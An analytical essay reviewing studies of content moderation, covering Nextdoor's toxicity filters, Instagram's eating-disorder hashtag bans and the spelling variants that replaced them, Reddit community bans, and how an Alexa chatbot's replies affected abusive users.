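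In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor's software hid a comment from the test group if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members could switch the filter off for any thread, but did so less than 1% of the time they saw the option. Reports take time to arrive, so many neighbors read a comment before the software hid it. Over 30 days, members of the test group viewed an average of 2.07 offensive comments, 12% fewer than the 2.35 in the control group.

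In the second trial, which began in November 2023, the software hid content without waiting for reports. Perspective, a free tool from Google, scored each new post and comment for toxicity. If one scored 0.70 or more, the software hid it from the test group's newsfeed. The software also held back notifications about such posts. Over 60 days, this cut views of offensive posts by 95% and views of offensive comments by 70%.

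In both trials, the researchers detected no change in how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much of their writing was offensive. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the 2023 trial refutes the objection that the 12% cut in the 2022 trial was too weak to change anyone's behavior.

### How much the Nextdoor result rules out

A 95% cut sounds drastic, but there was very little to cut. Members of the control group viewed an average of 0.085 offensive posts in 60 days, or about one view for every twelve members. The filter removed 0.08 views of offensive posts and 0.17 views of offensive comments per member, out of roughly 250 posts and comments that each member viewed. (An appendix describes these averages as daily, but they look like 60-day totals. Members can't plausibly have viewed 250 items a day when most of those in a subsample hadn't visited in the previous month.)

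The supposedly weak filter of 2022 removed 0.28 views of offensive comments per member in half the time of the 2023 trial. The two trials defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is loose, but the 2023 trial doesn't seem to have reduced members' exposure more. The average toxicity of the comments that members read also changed little, falling by 4.8% in the test group and by 2.6% in the control group.

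Offensive writing was even rarer. The paper gives the average number of offensive posts written per member as 0 in both groups, but the number of posts can be estimated from the standard deviations. When almost all members have written none and a few have written one, the number of posts is roughly the number of members multiplied by the square of the standard deviation. After the filter began, that gives about two posts for the control group (50,000 × 0.006²) and about four for the test group (50,000 × 0.009²). The two groups together wrote about nine more in the 60 days before. The published test statistics are consistent with these counts. The finding that filtering does not affect offensive posts is therefore based on about 15 posts.

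The trials are somewhat more informative about offensive comments. In the 2023 trial, each group wrote about 100 of them, and a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the results are compatible with a decrease or increase of up to about a third. For the 2022 trial, the range is from about a quarter fewer offensive comments to over 40% more. Twitter's prompt cut offensive replies by 6%, an effect too small for the Nextdoor trials to detect.

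Grüning and Katsaros state that their design could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. That is tiny for most outcomes, but for offensive comments it amounts to more than half of all those written, because a few members write nearly all of them, which makes the standard deviation huge compared with the average.

The researchers also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Most of the values for the 2023 trial are close to 0.1, which means that the data are about ten times as probable if filtering has no effect. These values can't rule out a small effect, because the researchers kept the computation manageable by using random subsamples of 1,000 members, who would have written about two offensive comments between them. The same calculation gives a Bayes factor of 0.099 for *views* of offensive comments,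 even though the full data show that the filter cut those views by 70%.

The null result is much more convincing for ordinary use of the site. Both trials rule out a change of more than about 3% in visits. That offers some reassurance to platform operators who worry that hiding a small amount of offensive content will drive members away.

### Readers who don't know about the filter

The Nextdoor trials measure how people behave when they see less offensive content, so they have less to do with authors than the comparison with Facebook suggests. The software hid messages from members of the test group, whoever had written them. If Dana was in the control group, neighbors in the test group still couldn't see Dana's offensive comments. Authors in both groups therefore had their messages hidden in the same way, and the trials don't compare authors whose messages Nextdoor hid with authors whose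 messages it left alone.

In a trial that hid much more text, readers did change what they wrote. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a random group, without notice, for six weeks. Its threshold for toxicity was low, so it hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that group would have seen, compared with about 0.1% on Nextdoor. The average toxicity of the text they saw fell by 73%.

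The extension never hid participants' own posts and comments, but these became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Participants also spent 9% less time on Facebook. Part of the drop in toxicity may have occurred because people can't reply angrily to insults they haven't seen. The participants were also heavy desktop users who had volunteered for a study, so the size of the effect may differ for other people. Still, the result is good evidence that silent filtering can change behavior. On Nextdoor, the filter may have had too little to remove.

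Silent filtering can have effects that no record of posts would show. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar extension for six weeks with 664 people and surveyed them about anxiety and depression. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations in the group with the toxicity filter, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect. People with the toxicity filter reported feeling lonelier, perhaps because the hidden posts included arguments among people they knew. Yet they were no more likely than the control group to say their experience of social media had changed.

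### Whether authors react only to what they notice

Hiding a comment affects its author differently from its potential readers. If Facebook silently hides Sam's comment, Sam can react only to a lack of replies. Grüning and Katsaros think this explains why deleting comments on Facebook changed what authors did next, while hiding them didn't. Authors received a warning when a comment was deleted, but not when it was hidden.

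This explanation is plausible, but the Facebook study doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. The deleted comments were worse than the hidden ones, and deletion removes a comment completely, while anyone who changes the setting can still see a hidden comment. The warning may also have worked as a threat, since another violation could lead to a suspension.

An experiment on Twitter appears to count against the explanation. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,148 tweets in July and August 2020, each from a different user. Nearly all contained a slur about disability, and the rest a term used to deny the Holocaust. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of them to Twitter for hateful conduct. Within three weeks, Twitter had removed 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others.

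Twitter did notify users when it removed their tweets, and made them delete the tweet before they could use their account again. Yet users in the reported group were just as active afterwards as those in the control group, and almost exactly the same share of their tweets was toxic.

But very few of the reported users had anything to notice. The increase in removals from 2.1% to 3.5% means about 43 extra removals among the 3,074 reported users. If all 43 of those users had given up hate speech completely, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.4%, far too little to detect. Twitter may also have locked some accounts for a few days, which an outsider can't observe, but most of the reported users probably never learned that anything had happened. The experiment shows that *reporting* a hateful tweet does little to change its author, but it can't show what a removal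 does.

Most of the tweets in the same experiment were replies, and reporting them led the users who had received those replies to spend 10% more time posting and liking. Where human annotators judged the reply to be an attack, the increase was 13.4%, or about 13 minutes a week (p = 0.008).

This result is odd because the extra removals seem too few to explain it. If the increase of 1.4 percentage points in removals were responsible, each of the few people affected would have had to spend about 46 more hours on Twitter in three weeks. Among the attacks, reporting did not detectably increase removals. Jiménez-Durán suggests that some of the targets had reported the tweets themselves and then heard from Twitter that it had acted against the author, perhaps with a punishment that outsiders could not see. That would spread the effect over more people, but only Twitter has the data to check it.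 The result may also be partly due to chance.

Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), provides better evidence that a visible intervention can fail. The system attaches a public correction to a misleading post when contributors who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. For comparison, they used posts for which contributors had proposed a note that X never displayed.

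After a first correction, authors posted about as much as before (an estimated change of −0.1%, with an interval from −2.7% to 2.6%). The number of misleading posts did not fall either. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content beforehand posted 10.2% more after the correction. Their misleading posts rose by about 8%, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

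A note is milder than a deletion with a warning, because the post stays up and the note carries no threat of suspension. Chuai and colleagues couldn't observe whether users had noticed the notes on their posts, though a public correction under one's own post is hard to overlook for long. If most users did see them, then noticing an intervention is not enough to make people change, and the threat in Facebook's warning may have mattered more than the information.

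The sender of a notice may matter too. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million cases in which Reddit moderators removed something and explained why. They counted users as compliant if they neither cut their posting sharply nor kept breaking rules. Users complied more often after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account or the moderating team's shared account. Few users in any group kept breaking rules, so the difference was mostly in how many kept posting. Every user in the data had received a notice, so the study can't show what happens without one. Moderators may also leave the more routine removals to bots, and people presumably mind those less.

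### Separating the notice from the hiding

A trial could settle the question by varying the notice and the hiding separately. It would have to assign commenters at random, unlike the Nextdoor trials, and enroll them just after they wrote something offensive.

| | Author gets no notice | Author gets a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Comment stays visible | No intervention | Warning only |
| Software hides the comment | Silent hiding | Hiding with a warning |

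If commenters react only to what they notice, the two groups in the right-hand column should behave better afterwards than the two on the left, and hiding should make little difference within either column. Half of the comments would stay visible, which would be hard to defend for threats of violence but easier for rude comments that don't quite break the rules, because many platforms already leave those up.

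Such a trial would need far fewer than 100,000 people, because users near Facebook's deletion threshold average 0.23 interventions in the following week, while Nextdoor members hardly ever write anything offensive. Based on the spread in the Facebook data, about 1,350 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of deletion. An effect half that size would take about 5,400 per group.

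An ordinary log might work nearly as well. As Grüning and Katsaros point out, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell authors when they demote or remove a post. A platform that starts sending notices for hidden comments could run the Facebook analysis at its hiding threshold separately on data from before and after the change. If authors' later behavior jumps at the threshold only after the notices begin, the notices are the most likely reason.

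## Banned hashtags and the spellings that replaced them

Dana responded to a warning by writing "1d10t". When many people do the same, the new spellings can become part of a community's vocabulary. This happened on Instagram after it restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. A hashtag is a word marked with # that lets users search for posts on a topic.

### Seventeen tags and 672 variants

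In 2012, Instagram blocked searches for some of these tags and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how the community responded.

The researchers couldn't search for the blocked tags, so they began with nine related ones that still worked and noted which other tags people used alongside them. After removing ambiguous tags and tags about recovery, they had 72, which they used to find 6.5 million posts. Of the 200 most popular tags in these posts, 17 were restricted in some way. The researchers then used pattern searches to find tags that looked similar to these 17 and checked the matches by hand, which left 672 variants, about 40 for each restricted tag. Of the posts with at least one original or variant tag, 51% had only variants.

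That 51% overstates the evasion. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. The most common variants they list include a plain plural and an ordinary adjective, which people may well have used without thinking about the ban.

The change over time is better evidence. On Instagram, the share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before it. Twitter had no such ban, and in a sample of 4,043 tweets with these tags the share changed by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. A modest change on Twitter is still possible, but the sample is large enough to rule out one as large as Instagram's. The ban therefore seems a much more likely cause than a general fashion for odd spellings.

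The variants also drifted further from the originals. Stewart and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one word into another. "Bicycle" and "bysyclee" are three edits apart (two substitutions and an insertion). The odds that a post contained a variant four edits from the original rose by about 4% a week, doubling roughly every four months. Variants one edit away became slightly less common.

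A few popular tags may explain much of this drift. The 50 variants at distance four appeared in 10.4% of posts, while the 221 variants at distance two appeared in 2.1%. Three of the six most common variants at distances three and four are versions of the same group name, so the drift may reflect the community adopting that name as much as a general move toward stranger spellings.

Newcomers drove the change. People used variants most in their first weeks of posting and then drifted back toward standard spellings, while new arrivals brought in more variants. But Stewart and colleagues point out that some of these newcomers may have been banned users with new accounts. The data track accounts rather than people, so a banned user who returned would look like one person leaving and another joining.

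### What people posted under the variants

Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variant spellings received more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Stewart and colleagues then compared posts by the same member and found that little of this advantage remained. Likes rose very slightly as spellings moved further from the original, and comments didn't rise, so the people who used variants were probably more popular to begin with.

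According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), an article from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, posts under the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating disorder community. This comparison can't show that banning words "makes it worse", as the headline also claims. The ban may have made people's posts darker, or the people who were most unwell may have been the most determined to keep posting. The later data also leaves out anyone who stopped posting, and any posts that users or Instagram deleted before the researchers collected them in late 2014.

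The researchers suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to support organizations. TikTok has blocked at least one such tag and sends people who search for it to mental health resources.

TikTok users call such altered wording "algospeak". Many creators use it for subjects the rules allow, such as sex education, because they expect the software to misread what they post. An altered word is therefore poor evidence that someone has broken a rule. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted altered tags related to eating disorders on TikTok, and the most common one appeared 138 times. In half of those cases, the post also had a recovery tag.

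Counts of altered words also miss people who stop using recognizable words. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an article in the online media journal Flow, describes users who dropped hashtags and other text clues from their posts. Such posts contain little that a text classifier can use to identify them.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose

A classifier trained before a ban has no examples in its training data of the spellings that later replace the banned words. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites earlier research showing sharp drops in accuracy when classifiers are applied to posts written long after their training data. But it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from new wording, because other things change at the same time. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech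 Online*, tested older hate speech models on newer posts, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. The newer posts came from a different dataset, so differences in how researchers chose and labeled them may account for part of the drop.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best overall was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its F1 score on hateful posts, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most of the drop seems to have happened because hateful posts became rarer in the data, not because the model couldn't keep up with new language. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so F1 falls even if the model is as good as before. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labeled every post as not hateful, so its scores can be used to calculate the share of posts that were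 hateful, which was about 50% in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, and wrongly flagged about 31% of the other posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. OpenAI trained it on text from as late as October 2023, so its training data probably included the wording used in these posts.

A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues better isolates the effect of wording. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. Six of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time.

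The effect is much larger when the new word is the main clue. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) took 80 tweets that used slang for opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, then replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon characters. The share of opioid tweets caught by a US Drug Enforcement Administration word list fell from 95% to 10%. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still caught 59% on average by using the context, with very few false alarms.

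Giving a model a description of the ways people disguise words can also help it. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave three models such a description and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models were 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate with it than with the best of four earlier classification schemes.

A platform may not notice that its classifier is getting worse. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. The share it flagged as toxic fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the toxic comments it missed rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. Updating it with 800 recent examples, chosen mostly because the old version was likely to get them wrong, raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%. The misses weren't necessarily due to evasion,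 since attacks on people's identity had also become more common.

### Counting evasion as compliance

A second problem arises when the classifier that triggers an intervention also measures whether the intervention worked. In an invented example, a platform warns 100 users who each insult someone once a week. At first the classifier catches all the insults.

| After the warning | Users | Still insulting people | Caught by the classifier |
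|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded their insults | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Carried on as before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The log shows a 50% fall in insults, but the true fall is 30%. If false alarms are rare, the number of flagged messages $F$ is roughly the number of violations $V$ multiplied by the classifier's recall $r$, so

$$\frac{F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}} = \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}$$

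In the example, the number of insults fell from 100 to 70, and recall fell to 71% because only 50 of those 70 were detected. The number detected was therefore 50% of the original number of insults.

A randomized control group doesn't fix this, because only the warned users have a reason to reword. But the formula shows how much evasion would explain a result. If recall among prompted users fell from 80% to 75%, that would be enough to produce the 6% drop in Twitter's prompt trial. To explain why violations halved in the Facebook study, recall would have to fall from 80% to 40%. Evasion is therefore a much more serious worry for small effects than for large ones.

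The error also affects training. Suppose a different warning makes 40 of the 100 users stop and none reword their insults. The classifier would catch the other 60, compared with 50 after the first warning. A system trained on this log would choose the first warning because the classifier catches fewer people after it, even though 70 people keep insulting others instead of 60.

### Telling the two apart

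The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of messages, including ones the classifier did not flag. The labelers shouldn't know whether the classifier flagged a message or whether it was sent before or after the warning. In the example, they would find that 70 of the 100 users were still insulting people.

Carpenter and colleagues' work with real tweets shows why the unflagged messages matter. GPT-4 sorted tweets containing the word "lean", which can mean a drink made with codeine, and judged about 58,000 of them to be unrelated to opioids. One of the researchers labeled a random 1,284 of these without seeing GPT-4's verdicts and found seven that were about opioids. Seven sounds negligible, but at that rate GPT-4 missed about 320 such tweets in total, compared with the 199 it correctly flagged. Its recall is 84% among the labeled tweets alone and only about 36% after scaling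 up the sample. (With just seven cases, the number of missed tweets could plausibly be anywhere from 130 to 650.)

Human labelers can miss coded language too. In the same study, all four language models recognized that a tweet was about a codeine product, though the labeler had marked it as unrelated. To measure evasion, a platform needs labelers who know how the community talks.

Recipients' reports are another check, because someone who receives a reworded insult usually knows what it means and has a reason to complain. Reports work less well when the audience wants the content, as in many of the Instagram communities. Even when somebody complains, the platform may look only at the wording. A professional interviewed for *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study of eating disorders and moderation, described reporting a TikTok account that showed a severely underweight person. Commenters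 were asking for diet tips, but TikTok left the account up because its owner had never mentioned eating disorders.

### What rewording costs the user

A defender of the ban could reply that even evasion is an improvement, because rewording takes effort and fewer people find or understand the result. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, in which more heavily disguised wording is harder to detect but harder to understand.

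*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined more than 200,000 Chinese-language videos that retell films, from 96 YouTube channels. Videos with embedded ads had fewer altered words overall, but more of them on a few topics that carried explicit warnings. This may be because creators with sponsors avoid altered words unless they think they need them.

In the invented example, suppose each ordinary insult reaches 100 readers and each reworded one reaches 40. Total exposure then falls by 42%, from 10,000 views a week to 5,800 (50 × 100 + 20 × 40), which is more than the true 30% fall in insults. But a reworded insult can also stay up longer because the classifier doesn't catch it. If each reworded insult reached 250 readers, total exposure would be 10,000 views a week, the same as before the warning.

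We can't tell from the Instagram data which of these is closer to the truth. Posts with variants received about as many likes and comments as the same members' other posts, so there is no sign that they lost readers. But many of those other posts used restricted tags, so they may have lost readers too. Instagram could check by comparing how many people viewed each kind of post before and after the ban, but outside researchers had only likes and comments.

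## Reddit's community bans and the users who left

Instagram's restrictions blocked words, but people could keep posting by using new spellings. When Reddit bans a community, called a subreddit, it closes the forum and removes the old posts. Members then have to post elsewhere on Reddit, move to another site or stop posting.

In 2015, Reddit banned five subreddits for harassment. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) summarizes two studies of those bans, by Chandrasekharan and colleagues and by Saleem and Ruths. Members who stayed on Reddit used far less hate speech afterwards, and their attempts to set up replacement forums failed. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) adds that a substantial number of members left. These results were good for Reddit, but comments on Reddit can't show what the members who left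 wrote elsewhere.

### How departures distort an average

Suppose that 100 members of a community each post 10 harmful messages a month, or 1,000 in total. Reddit bans the community. Thirty members leave Reddit, 60 cut down to 6 harmful messages each, and 10 get angry and post 20 each. The 70 who remain post 560 harmful messages (360 + 200), so the total falls by 44%. The average per remaining user falls by 20%, from 10 messages to 8, and the median falls by 40%, from 10 to 6.

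Looking only at the people who remain is called survivorship bias. Which figure an analyst gets depends on the data.

| Data | What an analyst can calculate |
|---|---|
| Labeled messages from before the ban | Nothing about its effect |
| All messages from both months, without authors | A 44% fall in total harm |
| Histories of users who are still active | A 20% fall per user, with 60 better and 10 worse |
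| Histories of everyone, including leavers | Both falls, plus the 30 departures |
| The same, plus what leavers post on other sites | The change in harm overall |

Only the last row shows whether the ban reduced harm overall. If the 30 users who left keep posting harmful messages elsewhere at their old rate, the total falls by only 14%. If they post more than about 15 each, the ban has increased the total.

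### The 2020 bans

On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits. Cima and colleagues compared the comments that regular members of 15 of the most popular banned subreddits made elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. Of 16,540 people, 2,577 (15.6%) left, meaning they never commented again.

Some people leave Reddit in any seven-month period, so the follow-up study, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added a comparison group of users from three large forums that Reddit had not banned. In that group, 1.8% stopped commenting. The ban therefore seems to account for about 14 percentage points of the departure rate among users of the banned forums, though some silent accounts may belong to people who returned under a new name. The share who left ranged from 10% of r/ChapoTrapHouse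 members to 32% of r/GenderCritical members, with r/The_Donald at 24%.

The comparison group matters even more for activity. Members of the banned communities wrote 32% fewer comments in the rest of Reddit after the ban, but the comparison group also wrote 28% fewer. Most of the decline would probably have happened without the ban, since people selected for being active tend to become less active over time.

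Both studies measured toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that scores comments from 0 to 1. Before the ban, users who later left averaged 0.167 and those who stayed averaged 0.147. Comparing all users before the ban with only the stayers after it would therefore show lower toxicity even if nobody had changed. The average would fall from 0.150 to 0.141, and about a third of that fall would be due to the leavers' absence.

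The researchers avoided this by comparing the users who stayed with their own earlier behavior. Their average fell from 0.147 to 0.141, the 4.1% reduction. The comparison group's average also fell, from 0.120 to 0.119, so the ban's own effect may be closer to 3%. The 6.6% fall that Cima and colleagues originally reported was for the median user. The mean probably fell less because a few people became much worse, as in the invented example.

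Toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5% of the users who stayed. Both papers describe this as an increase of more than 70%, but that percentage is relative to the typical user's score, not each person's own. Among users whose score changed by more than 0.25, most became more toxic, which the researchers interpret as resentment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores can't go below zero and so hardly anyone who started near 0.15 could have improved by 0.25.

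The comparison forums provide better evidence of a backlash. Only 0.13% to 0.22% of their users changed that much, compared with nearly 6% of the members of r/GenderCritical, the banned community with the highest share. The follow-up study found the same pattern among people who had commented a lot both before and after, so it isn't just noise from people with few comments. Most of the angrier users did not become more active, which limited the damage.

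### Two communities that moved

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities to their new homes. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Many moved to a backup site that the forum's moderators had built the year before. (Some of the departures counted as reactions to the June 2020 ban may therefore have happened months earlier.)

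The researchers collected posts and comments from the 120 days before and after each move.

| | r/The_Donald | Its new site | r/Incels | Its new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Average per person | 37 | 69 | 20 | 181 |

The two communities lost 52% and 87% of their active members. The paper also reports that daily posting fell 55% from its earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. But the totals in the table fell by only 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by 15% for r/Incels.

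The figures differ because the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily counts on each side of the move and measured the gap between the lines on that date. They left out the 15 days on either side and any days with faulty data or spam. r/Incels had been growing before the ban, so its line was high by then. Posting on the new r/The_Donald site started low and climbed, helped by a surge around the protests over George Floyd's killing in May 2020. The bans may well have prevented a lot of growth, but it would be wrong to conclude that the communities wrote half as much as before.

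The average number of posts per person rose because the casual members stayed behind, which is another survivorship effect. The researchers matched accounts with the same username on Reddit and the new site, which gave them 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 and 320 posts respectively. After the move, the typical matched user posted less, by about 43% and 31%. However, the matched users were only about a fifth and an eighth of the new sites' members, and people who changed their username may have behaved differently.

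The evidence on toxicity is mixed. The researchers looked at posts that mentioned each community's usual targets, such as "leftist" for r/The_Donald, and measured the share that a classifier scored as severely toxic. On the new r/The_Donald site, that share jumped by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase. It then declined at a pace that would have undone most of the jump within the 120 days, although the researchers warn that it may have settled at a higher level than before. The r/Incels site showed no clear change.

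The r/The_Donald members also mentioned those targets less, with such words falling by 44% as a share of all words. If posts about the targets fell in proportion, toxic posts about them fell by about a fifth as a share of all posts on the site (0.56 × 1.42 ≈ 0.80), even though posts about them were more likely to be toxic.

### Less time online, less toxic sharing

Reddit didn't ban communities at random, so some doubt remains about what the bans caused. A randomized trial on an Indian app similar to TikTok shows more clearly how users drift away, though it tested a change to the feed and removed no posts. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and kept 6 million users as a control group. The analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

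In the first month, time on the app fell by 2.5 hours per user, or 35%. The other averages per user were as follows.

| | Personalized feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

The drop in use is more than enough to explain the drop in toxic sharing. Sharing of all kinds fell by 35%, about as much as time on the app. If toxic posts had remained the same fraction of what people shared, toxic sharing would have fallen by 35% too. It fell by only 20% because that fraction rose from 2.6% to 3.2%:

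$$\underbrace{0.65}_{\text{all sharing}} \times \underbrace{1.23}_{\text{toxic fraction of shares}} \approx \underbrace{0.80}_{\text{toxic sharing}}$$

This calculation doesn't prove cause, since the random feed changed both factors at once. But it gives no sign that people became less interested in toxic posts. They were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Using a model, Kalra estimates that disengagement accounts for about 55% of the effect, but the simulation gives random feeds only to people with a stronger interest in toxic content.

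The users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand reacted most strongly, viewing 23% fewer posts and sharing 34% fewer toxic ones. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other video apps than similar users in the control group (p = 0.06), so some of their sharing may have moved to those apps. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts now saw about three more a month but did not share more of them.

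These results all rely on a classifier whose threshold Kalra set low to catch most toxic posts, accepting many false alarms. They also cover only one month.

### Predicting who will react badly

If a platform knew in advance which users would leave and which would escalate, it could choose a different intervention for each. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs in what members of the banned communities had written before June 2020. They computed 753 features for each person, including measures of activity, toxicity, punctuation and inferred personality. They then grouped people by how much their number of comments, toxicity and variety of subreddits changed, using five classes for each measure that ranged from a fall of more than 55% to a rise of more than 55%.

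The models did not try to predict each person's reaction accurately. They estimated what share of a *group* would fall into each class, which is an easier problem. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of people who will escalate and 20% of people who won't. If it flags 30 people in a group of 100, the share $x$ who will escalate satisfies

$$0.7x + 0.2(1 - x) = 0.3$$

so $x$ is 20%. That is a good estimate for the group, but 16 of the 30 flagged people would not have escalated. A platform that gave all 30 a harsher intervention would be wrong about more than half of them.

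In the study, simply classifying each person and counting the results gave poor estimates, and methods that correct for the classifier's errors did much better. Choosing the most useful features then cut the remaining error by 17% for activity, 25% for toxicity and 20% for variety, though variety was still the hardest to predict. Trends in past activity best predicted activity, and past toxicity best predicted toxicity. A third of the feature groups did not help predict any of the three.

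Even the changes that the models predicted successfully may have had little to do with the ban. The models predict how people changed after it, with no comparison group, and the comparison users in the earlier study also commented 28% less. A model can therefore score well by identifying people who were already losing interest in Reddit. The toxicity model also excludes anyone who wrote fewer than ten comments after the ban, including everyone who left.

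A model fitted to this ban may also fail on another one. Tessa and colleagues trained their models on up to 8,000 people and tested them on the rest, who had all been through the same ban. They did make the test harder by drawing 1,000 groups of 500 people with very different mixtures of reactions. With $x$ for past behavior and $y$ for the reaction,

$$P(x, y) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

and the test varied $P(y)$, the share of people who react in each way. It did not vary $P(x \mid y)$, which describes what the people who react in a given way were like beforehand.

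A model trained on one ban could easily fail to predict who leaves after another. Committed members of r/The_Donald had a backup site to move to, so a model trained on that ban might learn that heavy posters leave. In a community without a backup site, heavy posters might stay and complain while casual members leave.

A tougher test would be to train a model on some of the banned communities and have it predict how users of others reacted, for example training on r/ChapoTrapHouse and predicting for r/The_Donald. A model that passed might still be bad at predicting reactions to a warning or a deleted comment, which leave the user's community in place.

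## What people do after a chatbot refuses or deflects

When a chatbot refuses a request or changes the subject, users often react in the same conversation, so their reactions are easier to record than a Reddit user's move to another site. But most studies of refusals measure something else, such as how people rate a reply or how a chatbot handles a scripted user.

### Abusive users of an Alexa chatbot

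Some of the clearest field evidence predates today's chatbots. It comes from Stanford's 2020 entry in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots for Alexa devices. Anyone who said "let's chat" reached one of the competing bots at random, without signing up for a study. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) tested how Stanford's bot should respond to abuse, more than half of which was sexual.

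From May 23 to August 23, the bot checked users' messages for 500 common offensive remarks and close variants. When it found one, it chose one strategy for the rest of the conversation. It could avoid the topic ("I'd rather not talk about that"), ask why the user had said it, apologize for not being able to discuss it, or rebuke the user. Some versions added a redirect, a question about something else such as the user's favorite musician, and some also used the user's name.

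| Reply | Conversations | Offended again | Turns until next offense | Turns until the end, if no further offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 1,724 | 92% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoid, with name | 867 | 94% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Ask why | 1,755 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ask why, with name | 836 | 95% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Avoid, with redirect | 1,759 | 47% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Avoid, with name and redirect | 860 | 41% | 8.6 | 16.3 |
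| Empathize, with redirect | 1,814 | 43% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Rebuke, with redirect | 1,859 | 47% | 6.8 | 12.3 |

The redirect made by far the biggest difference. Of 100 users who heard only "I'd rather not talk about that," 92 offended again, nearly always in their next turn, and the other 8 left almost at once. With a redirect, 47 offended again, after seven turns on average, and the other 53 chatted for another 13 or 14 turns without offending. The redirected conversations were also longer, which gave people more chances to offend.

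It's less certain that the bot chose its strategy at random. The paper says that the bot chose randomly among several wordings of each strategy, but not how it chose the strategy itself. The group sizes do look like the result of random assignment, with 1,724 to 1,859 conversations for each strategy without a name and 836 to 867 for each one with a name. The groups total 11,474 conversations, fewer than the 13,276 that the paper reports collecting. A fair amount of imbalance between the groups would not be enough to explain an effect as large as the redirect's.

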